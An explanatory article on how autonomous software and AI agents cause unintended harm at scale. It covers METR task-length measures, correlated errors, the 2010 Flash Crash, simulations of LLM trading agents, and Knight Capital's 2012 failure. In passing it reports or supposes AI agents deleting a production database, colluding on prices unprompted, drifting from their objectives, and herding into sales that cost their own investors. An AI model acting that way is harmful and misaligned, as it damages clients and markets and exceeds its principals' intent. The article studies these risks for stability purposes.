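# Unintended consequences of autonomous software agents as their tasks and numbers grow

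## What autonomous software agents are and why their numbers matter

An autonomous software agent is a computer program that pursues an assigned goal by choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. It may follow very simple rules, such as selling a share whenever the price drops below a set level or restarting a server when it fails. In an AI agent, the decisions come from a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, which developers have connected to tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Because an AI agent works out its steps as it goes rather than following steps written in advance, its owner may learn what they were only afterwards.

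An unintended consequence of such a program is a result of its actions that neither its makers nor its operators wanted. This excludes deliberate misuse, such as a thief using a program to guess passwords, because the thief wanted the result. It also excludes ordinary crashes, where the program stops and the damage comes from work left undone. In most unintended consequences, the harm comes from the program continuing to run. These categories overlap somewhat, since one program's crash can set off a reaction in others, and an attacker can exploit behaviour that no one planned.

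### How such programs spread

Financial firms adopted autonomous agents early. As exchanges replaced trading floors with electronic order books, firms wrote programs that placed and cancelled orders faster than a person could read them. Operators of computer rooms followed. In 2003 the IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess argued in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that large installations were becoming too complicated for administrators to run by hand. They proposed systems that would configure, tune, repair and protect themselves, with people setting only the high-level objectives. They expected these systems to contain many self-managing elements that interact, and they listed the behaviour that emerges from those interactions among the unsolved problems.

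Search companies used crawlers to fetch and index web pages, and volunteers wrote bots for chores such as reverting vandalism on Wikipedia. AI agents arrived in 2023, when developers began connecting language models to outside tools. Auto-GPT, an open-source program released that spring, repeatedly fed the output of OpenAI's GPT-4 model back to the model as its next instruction until it reached the goal or, more often, got stuck.

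### Longer tasks

Since then the jobs that AI agents can finish have grown longer, and people run more of the agents at the same time.

The usual measure of task length is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. A horizon of twelve hours means that the agent has an even chance of completing a job that takes a person twelve hours, not that the agent works for twelve hours.

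*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

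These numbers call for caution because they are noisy and their scale is uneven. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little to bound the estimate from above. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

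Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. The November edition added some that require judgment, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

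Figures from real work are lower, sometimes much lower. OpenAI estimated in its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, that agents succeeded at 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam requires 80% success instead of 50% and calculates a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and, after some adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He puts projections from the benchmark at more than thirty times those values. Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even allowing for that, a factor of three or more remains. The upward trend looks solid, but the length of task that agents can now handle is uncertain.

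Task length matters for safety because agents usually take more actions between human checks on longer tasks. If each action independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing damage, a run of ten actions does damage about 1% of the time, and a run of a thousand does damage about 63% of the time.

METR's original tasks did not involve interacting with other autonomous agents. METR included this in its own list of differences between those tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. METR expected such interaction to make tasks harder.

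### More agents at once

Copying a program costs almost nothing, so anyone with one capable agent can run a thousand for the price of the computing time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that a developer can spread the high cost of training one model over millions of running copies.

Some of the most detailed public figures come from OpenAI and describe its own researchers, who are not typical users. In September 2026 the company reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agent-workdays had been fewer than human workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading the 3.1 figure as a threefold gain in output, because it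 adds up the running time of every agent, including subagents that other agents start, regardless of the quality of their work.

The number of agent-workdays per researcher is a good measure of crowding, though, and it has risen since. The Russian trade-press article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November report, gives a figure of 5.7 per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen.

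The number of possible pairs among n agents is n(n − 1)/2. Four agents make 6 pairs, 16 make 120, and 1,000 make 499,500. Most of those pairs may never touch the same file or market, so the formula gives the maximum number of pairs that could interact. But the work of testing every pair grows with the square of the number of agents.

### One program or many

A single-agent failure is harm that one program causes by itself. For example, an agent with too much authority might delete the database of a production system (the live system that customers use). An interaction failure is harm that arises when several programs respond to one another, and that none of them would have caused alone.

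The mechanism is often a feedback loop, in which a program's output changes the conditions that it, or another program, responds to next. For example, one program sells shares because the price has fallen. The sale pushes the price down further, which triggers a second program's selling rule, and so on, with each program doing roughly what its owner built it to do.

After a single-agent failure, an engineer can look for the fault in one program and remove a permission it should never have had. After an interaction failure, however, each program may pass every test its owner can think of. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers now build and test AI systems in isolation, even though these systems will soon be dealing with one another, and recommend testing agents in groups.

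Their survey classifies group failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. For example, two maintenance programs in the same company are both meant to keep its records tidy, but one deletes an entry as out of date just as the other is about to use it. This may be a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

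Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and fail to cooperate. Making each agent more obedient does not solve this, because agents that serve their owners faithfully can still conflict when the owners want different things.

Collusion differs from the other problems because the agents cooperate when people don't want them to. The standard setting is a market, where algorithmic collusion means that pricing or trading programs sustain profits above the competitive level without anyone telling them to agree.

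Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some risks come from agents' general incompetence or vulnerability, whatever their objectives. They also list seven risk factors that cut across the three modes: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (groups acquiring abilities or goals that no member has) and multi-agent security. Under network effects, they include a hazard that can arise without conflict or collusion, simply because agents are too similar.

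### When errors line up

Correlated behaviour occurs when many agents act alike at once because they share a model, data, a rule or a trigger. Even a small amount of it has a large effect.

Let n agents each make an error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s (the typical size of the error), and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of rs² each, so the total error has variance

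s²[n + n(n − 1)r]

and its standard deviation is the square root of that.

A retailer might have 1,000 purchasing agents, one for each product, whose errors in the day's order each have a standard deviation of one tonne. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and over-orders and under-orders mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is √1,000, or about 32 tonnes. If all the agents run on the same model and read the same sales forecast, r might be 0.1, a correlation weak enough for someone looking at any two agents to miss. The bracket then becomes 1,000 + 99,900, and the standard deviation of the total is about 318 tonnes.

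If the warehouse has room for 100 tonnes more than planned, and the total error follows a bell curve, the independent agents overfill it on fewer than one day in a thousand, while the correlated agents, which are individually just as accurate, overfill it on more than one day in three.

When r is 0.1, the shared part of the error outweighs the independent part from about a dozen agents upwards. Beyond that, adding agents does little to average out mistakes. A thousand agents average them out only about as well as ten independent ones would. This weakens safety schemes that rely on numbers, such as having many copies of one model check each other's work. The value of r is also hard to know in advance, because the shared trigger may be an event that has not happened yet. And the formula only adds up the errors, leaving out feedback loops, in which one agent's mistake changes what the next agent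 does.

### Tight coupling

Whether a 318-tonne error is a nuisance or a disaster depends on how much slack the surrounding system has. If a second warehouse down the road is half empty, someone can hire a lorry, and the error is only a nuisance. The sociologist Charles Perrow called systems with little slack "tightly coupled" in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In these systems, processes cannot wait, steps must follow in a fixed order, and there is usually only one way to get the result, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

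Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity, by which he meant parts that interact in ways the operators did not plan for and cannot easily see. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so trouble in one department seldom disrupts another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that some accidents in such systems are "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they may be rare, and that adding a safety device can make matters worse because it gives the other parts one more thing to interact with. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other scholars objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both properties but remarkably few accidents, thanks to constant training and overlapping checks by people.

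That reply is less comforting for software agents, because their owners have removed the overlapping checks by people. A clerk who receives an absurd order may hesitate or call someone, whereas a program fills it within milliseconds and passes the result on. Engineers can restore some protection. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measure, such as a price change, passes a limit. US regulators extended such rules to individual shares after the crash of 6 May 2010. A kill switch, which lets an operator stop a program immediately, is cruder and works only if the operator notices in time and knows which program to stop.

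## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and AI trading agents today

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Traders call this the Flash Crash. Thousands of programs were trading, and most of them worked as their owners had intended, so the crash is a good first example of an interaction failure.

The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly released the main report on the crash on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). According to its summary, in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, major indices were already down more than 4% on the day when they suddenly fell a further 5 to 6%. The times and quantities in the next few paragraphs come mostly from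 this report.

### The afternoon of 6 May

Investors had been nervous all day about Greece's debts. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was down 1.78% at 2:00 p.m. New York time and 4.35% at 2:40, according to SEC slides for a meeting later that month (SEC, 2010).

The crash started in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 without buying the shares. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

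At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but journalists identified it as Waddell & Reed. It used a program to sell the contracts at a target rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

The same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, using human traders alongside several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

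Some of the first buyers were high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and try never to hold much. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-Minis and at the same time sold shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, which spread the selling from futures to shares.

By 2:41 the high-frequency firms had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and their programs began selling them. Over the next four minutes the E-Mini fell by about 3%, and SPY fell with it. With few outside buyers left, the firms mostly sold to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, for a net gain of only about 200 contracts. The buy orders waiting in the E-Mini were now worth about $58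 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker at CME, which trips when the next trades would move the price too far at once, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause after a large price move so that staff could check the data. Each pause made sense for the firm but removed a regular buyer while other people's sell orders kept arriving. CME's pause, by contrast, had stopped buyers and sellers together. In some shares the only orders left were stub quotes, placeholders at absurd prices that market makers (firms that commit to quoting prices to both buyers and sellers) posted to meet a formal duty to quote. Accenture, a consulting company, traded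 at one cent and the auction house Sotheby's at nearly $100,000. At the low point, SPY was down 10.12% on the day, while the index it tracks was down only 8.58%.

By 3:00 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Investors whose shares had sold at half their 2:40 price did not qualify, so their sales stood.

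### Why the sell program sped up

Tying sales to volume can be less cautious than it looks, because high volume doesn't always mean that the market can easily absorb a large order. Volume counts trades, and a few firms passing the same contracts around can produce many trades without anyone wanting to keep the contracts.

Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in a quiet minute. A program that targets 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next minute. If volume then triples to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even if no new buyer has turned up.

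The program's own sales also raise the volume it responds to. If other trading stays at 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the first sale, then volume is 10,000 plus m times the program's sales. The program sells 9% of that volume in the next minute.

| Minute | Sales if m = 1 | Sales if m = 6 | Sales if m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
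| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |

If each contract changes hands m times, sales level off at 900/(1 − 0.09m) a minute as long as 0.09m is below 1. This is 989 a minute when m is 1 and 1,957 when m is 6. When m is above about 11, sales keep growing until the order runs out. The calculation does not include price, so the program does not slow down however far the price falls.

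These numbers are invented, but the real ones show a similar effect. Under the 9% rule, the 27,000 contracts that high-frequency firms traded in those 14 seconds would alone have required the program to sell about 2,430 more. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

### The dispute over the cause

CME objected to the joint report the day after it came out. The exchange said that the fund company's order made up less than 9% of volume while it was running, and that more than half of the order was filled after prices had started to recover. Both statements are correct, but they don't rule out the order as a cause of the crash, because the other 35,000 contracts were sold during the fall, when there were hardly any buyers.

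Many people blamed high-frequency trading for the crash. In a June 2010 survey by Market Strategies International, over 80% of US retail advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to that day's volatility. Andrei Kirilenko, then an economist at the CFTC, and three colleagues tested this explanation with CME's audit records, which show who was on each side of every E-Mini trade. They presented early results in slides for *The Flash Crash*, and the *Journal of Finance* published the finished study in 2017.

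The researchers found 16 high-frequency accounts, which made almost a third of the day's trades but rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts. These accounts traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, so the researchers concluded that the accounts did not cause the crash. They attributed it to an imbalance among investors who meant to hold their positions. In the 13 minutes of the fall, the sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. Other traders took the rest, but only at much lower prices.

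That verdict is narrower than it sounds. In an early draft, the same researchers wrote that high-frequency trading appeared to have made the fall worse, because the firms competed with the large seller for the few buyers available. A program can do harm without changing its behavior if the market becomes less able to absorb its trades.

Normally a seller of E-Minis can also reach buyers of SPY, because arbitrageurs connect the two markets. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that this arbitrage broke down shortly before the steepest part of the fall, leaving the seller with only the buyers in the futures market. If they are right, the number of potential buyers in the whole system is a poor measure of safety, because the connection to them can fail just when a seller needs it.

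The last suspected cause of the crash is a human trader, Navinder Sarao. In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts. He had modified commercial trading software to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, misleads other traders about how much selling is coming. On 6 May his orders came to about $200 million, and his software replaced or modified them about 19,000 times. The CFTC called him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders in the futures market. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

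Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but not that he caused the crash. By the CFTC's own account, he switched off the program at about 2:40 p.m., just before the worst of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the sequence of orders in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017). They thought it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. If Sarao had been the main cause, the crash would be largely a case of deliberate misuse and a weaker example of unintended consequences.

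The participants blamed for the crash had all traded in similar ways before. The fund company had sold 75,000 contracts without a crash, Sarao had spoofed on other days, and the high-frequency firms traded in their usual way all week. On 6 May their trading coincided in a market with few buyers. In *Crash Cart*, the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that there was "no one culprit". Later research has shifted some blame from one participant to another but has not really overturned that conclusion.

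### Price limits and trading halts

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it was triggered by a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading. The Dow's fall that afternoon reached about 9%.

Within two weeks the exchanges proposed a rule for individual shares. As the SEC told Congress that May, trading in an S&P 500 share would pause for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% in the previous five minutes. The pause gave buyers time to arrive, but it came only after trades had taken place at bad prices.

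In 2013 the exchanges began replacing the single-stock circuit breakers introduced after the crash with Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades outside a price band. Computers set the band around each share's average price over the past five minutes, 5% either way for most large companies and wider for others. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Regulators also banned stub quotes and required brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC later found that Knight Capital had violated that requirement in 2012.

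They revised the market-wide circuit breaker at the same time. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now halts all US share trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

Later crashes tested these rules. On 24 August 2015 the price bands stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, mostly in the first hour or so. Many exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares but hold a basket of them, fell far below the value of their holdings. Market makers normally close such gaps, but many stayed away because they could not tell what a fund was worth while so many of the underlying shares were halted. The price bands applied to each security separately, although the securities' prices depend on one another.

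China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered both on the first day of trading, and again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Investors who feared being locked in had rushed to sell as prices neared the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. The authorities suspended the scheme after four days.

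The US market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later found no significant magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt begins. The S&P 500 still closed 12% down on the 16th. A pause can correct a shortage of buyers that lasts for minutes, as in 2010, but it can't offset bad news about the economy.

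### AI agents in simulated markets

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. An AI agent reads news and prices and works out a response, so in principle it might recognise a panic and avoid joining it. It is also slower, because a language model usually needs seconds to produce an answer and a high-frequency program needs a tiny fraction of that time. AI agents are therefore unlikely to repeat those 14 seconds of hot-potato trading. A more plausible danger is that they sell together over minutes or days.

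*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market in which a large sell program pushed the price down by 2.6% when no AI agents were present. With 200 agents running on a DeepSeek model, the same program led to a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents it did so in 94%. The agents joined the selling once their holdings were worth less than they had paid. Agents running on Google's Gemini model did some buying as the price fell, but there was still a crash in 58% of runs with 600 of them and in 92% with 800.

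Selling did not protect the investors either. When the crash had an outside cause, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66% of their investors' shares at 5% or more below value, and those investors ended 6.9% behind an investor who had done nothing.

The percentages, however, depend heavily on the agents' trading policies. When the researchers varied these policies between the 5th and 95th percentiles, the crash rate ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents. The finding of a feedback loop still stands, in which language models sell because the price has fallen, with no attacker involved. Combining hard limits on the agents with a faster way of reacting stopped the crashes.

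False news made things worse. In 2000 a hoax press release made shares in the technology company Emulex fall sharply. When the researchers fed that release to 200 agents, the simulated market crashed in 92% of runs with every model they tried. Such a hoax would be deliberate misuse, but the size of the reaction would come from the agents' correlated behaviour.

### A model of AI wealth managers

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the independent researcher Kohli (2026) examines what might happen if AI agents managed ordinary people's savings. The simulated market contains 20 large US shares and cash, and uses real daily returns from 1990 to 2022 for the part of price movements that the agents do not cause. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market's value. They are divided among different companies' language models in proportion to chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider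 had 80.5%.

Every agent forms a view of each share, chooses a portfolio, checks the risk and then trades. Half the agents apply a volatility target, and so hold less in shares when prices have been swinging more. Three in ten apply a drawdown control, which halves a client's exposure to shares after a loss of more than 15%. Clients consult their agents more often after a big market move, and trades go through immediately. When the agents sell more than the market can readily absorb, prices fall roughly in proportion to the square root of the excess, so four times the excess causes about twice the fall.

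Kohli first estimates how many independent opinions such a system contains. The measured market shares, combined with assumptions about how far models agree and how much advice depends on the client, give an average correlation of about 0.49 between two agents' views. By the correlation formula in the previous section, the agents then count as about 1/0.49, or 2.0, independent investors, however many clients they serve. Perfect diversity of providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

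In Kohli's model, clients' use of the same provider does not drive market-wide crashes. Kohli measures these crashes by tail loss, the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trading that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. Tail loss grows from 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%, but it does not grow when more clients use the same provider. An agent that prefers one share usually buys it with money from selling another, so shared opinions cause crowding in particular shares but little selling of the market as a whole. The risk rules are different because they make agents sell everything at once.

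The mathematics here resembles that of the 2010 sell program. Suppose that every 1% fall makes the agents sell enough to cause a further fall of κ%. The total fall is then 1/(1 − κ) times the original, which is twice as large when κ is 0.5 and five times as large when it is 0.8. When κ is 1, the fall never stops. Kohli found no such runaway in the main version, because under the square-root rule each extra sale moves the price less than the one before. When price falls were directly proportional to selling and every agent had risk rules, the tail loss reached 10.52% at a 20% share. The reassuring result therefore depends partly on an assumption about how prices respond to selling.

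The agents' architecture matters too. Kohli compared them with an older kind of automated adviser that uses the same views but reviews each client once a month, on staggered days. The agents' tail loss was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the older adviser's, although these estimates come from only three sets of random draws and are imprecise.

### Which remedies work in the model

Kohli changed one feature at a time and reran the same markets with the same clients.

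| Change | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers in place of the actual market shares | 0% (±5) |
| Much more personalised views | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Limit on the agents' total daily trading | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

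Random noise also cost clients the equivalent of 2.26% a year because the agents traded much more. The three successful remedies together had no measurable cost. With all three in place, the trading limit took effect on only 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when it was the only protection.

The best remedy depends on the rule that causes the selling. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65% and spreading out the trades cut it by 19%. When every agent used a drawdown control, spreading out the trades cut the tail loss by 34% and varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli's own simplified theory had suggested the opposite, which is a reason to simulate such rules before making them compulsory.

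Diversity of providers does help when one of them goes wrong. Kohli fed false bad news to a single provider's agents for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider had 80% of the clients, compared with 0.19% when ten providers had equal shares. Diversity made no difference when the news fooled every provider's agents.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical study, reaches a compatible conclusion about attacks. Adding more trading agents that use the same model does not spread the risk, because an attacker who can trigger one can trigger them all, and a larger group makes a bigger target. The study proposes using different models, separating groups of agents, and setting hard limits on the total orders that agents can place.

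Kohli's results depend on a simplified model. Its agents are sets of rules with some statistical properties borrowed from language models. Most of them were given risk rules, which partly explains the finding that such rules drive the selling. The model has no shrewd traders who might buy cheaply from the agents or sell ahead of them. It also advances one trading day at a time, so it cannot reproduce a crash that begins and ends within a day. It is closer to the crash of October 1987, when many institutions followed formulas for selling as prices fell.

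Kohli also modelled real episodes with the agents added. With a 10% share of the market, they deepened the 2020 fall by 8.58 percentage points. The combined remedies reduced that to 2.52 points, with a margin of error that included zero. In 2008 the agents made the low point slightly shallower, because they had sold early and started buying again before the bottom. So in the model, the agents are dangerous mainly in fast falls.

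### Warnings from central banks

Officials have had this concern for some time, with less evidence for it. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a speech titled *Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future* to the Council on Foreign Relations in February 2025. Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) reported his warning that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risk, and so amplify market volatility. In a Federal Reserve speech that November, another official expected that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

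In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed trading programs that learn their own strategies. FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* summarises his two concerns as a brittle market in which such programs behave alike and incentives that diverge from the public good. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

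In his latest, broader warning, Hall says that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A shortage of willing buyers and sellers was the immediate problem in 2010, when firms withdrew from the market to check their data. Hall's warning is about what agents could do, so it does not contradict what he told Parliament about the present.

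In *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cites evidence from an industry body that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She says this could change quickly. She warns that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She adds that having a human check every action is unlikely to be realistic.

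In April, Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank is now working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets, to find out which features of an agent's design produce herding. It is also considering whether markets need a circuit breaker or kill switch in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Kohli's results suggest looking at the agents' shared risk rules as well as the language models behind them.

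## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading

On the morning of 1 August 2012, two years after the Flash Crash, one program at Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that the firm had not meant to trade. Knight was a broker in Jersey City, New Jersey, that executed trades for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade. It had 1,418 employees (New York Times, 2012). Its trading, for itself and for customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

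The main public account of the failure is the SEC's 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### The reused flag and the missing count

The program was a router called SMARS. It split incoming orders and sent the pieces to exchanges without a person approving each one. Knight called the original a parent order and the pieces child orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten child orders of 100 shares each.

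Knight's order router, SMARS, had an old function called Power Peg that counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent was full.

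The old code did no harm for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced that its Retail Liquidity Program, a new way of trading individual investors' orders, would start on 1 August 2012. The SEC approved it only on 3 July, so brokers had about four weeks to finish their software. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) counted 35 changes to the exchange's trading rules that year. Most were minor, but they kept firms busy updating their systems.

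Knight wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no marker attached to an order. A "yes" sent the order to the new program on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers that still had the old code.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

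When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for each parent order regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached the router.

These mistakes caused the unintended trading only in combination. It would not have happened if Knight had deleted the old code, left the counter where it was, chosen a new flag or updated the eighth server.

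### What 212 orders became

Power Peg, running on the eighth server, turned 212 small parent orders from retail customers into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order on average. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of them. It had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, meaning that it did not own those shares and would have to buy them back.

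Trading on this scale moved prices against Knight. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that pushes a price up by buying, or down by selling, gets a worse price when it reverses the trade. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to dispose of nearly all the positions it had built up. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that Goldman Sachs agreed to take the shares at a discount.

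The next day, Knight put the loss at $440 million, and its shares had fallen 75% in two days (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). Knight Capital (2012) later reported a pre-tax loss of $461.1 million, which included some follow-on costs and was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. On 6 August, investors rescued the firm by buying $400 million of new convertible preferred shares. They included the rival trading firm Getco, which merged with Knight the following year (Associated Press, 2013, *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*).

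### The emails before the opening

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before it lost any money. At about 8:01 a.m., the router began processing some customers' orders for the new program that were to trade before the market opened. An internal system responded with automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", and by 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. These early orders were separate from the 212 that caused the losses.

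Nobody acted on the messages. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording can't have helped, since anyone who opened one would have read that a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier was disabled, which doesn't sound like a problem.

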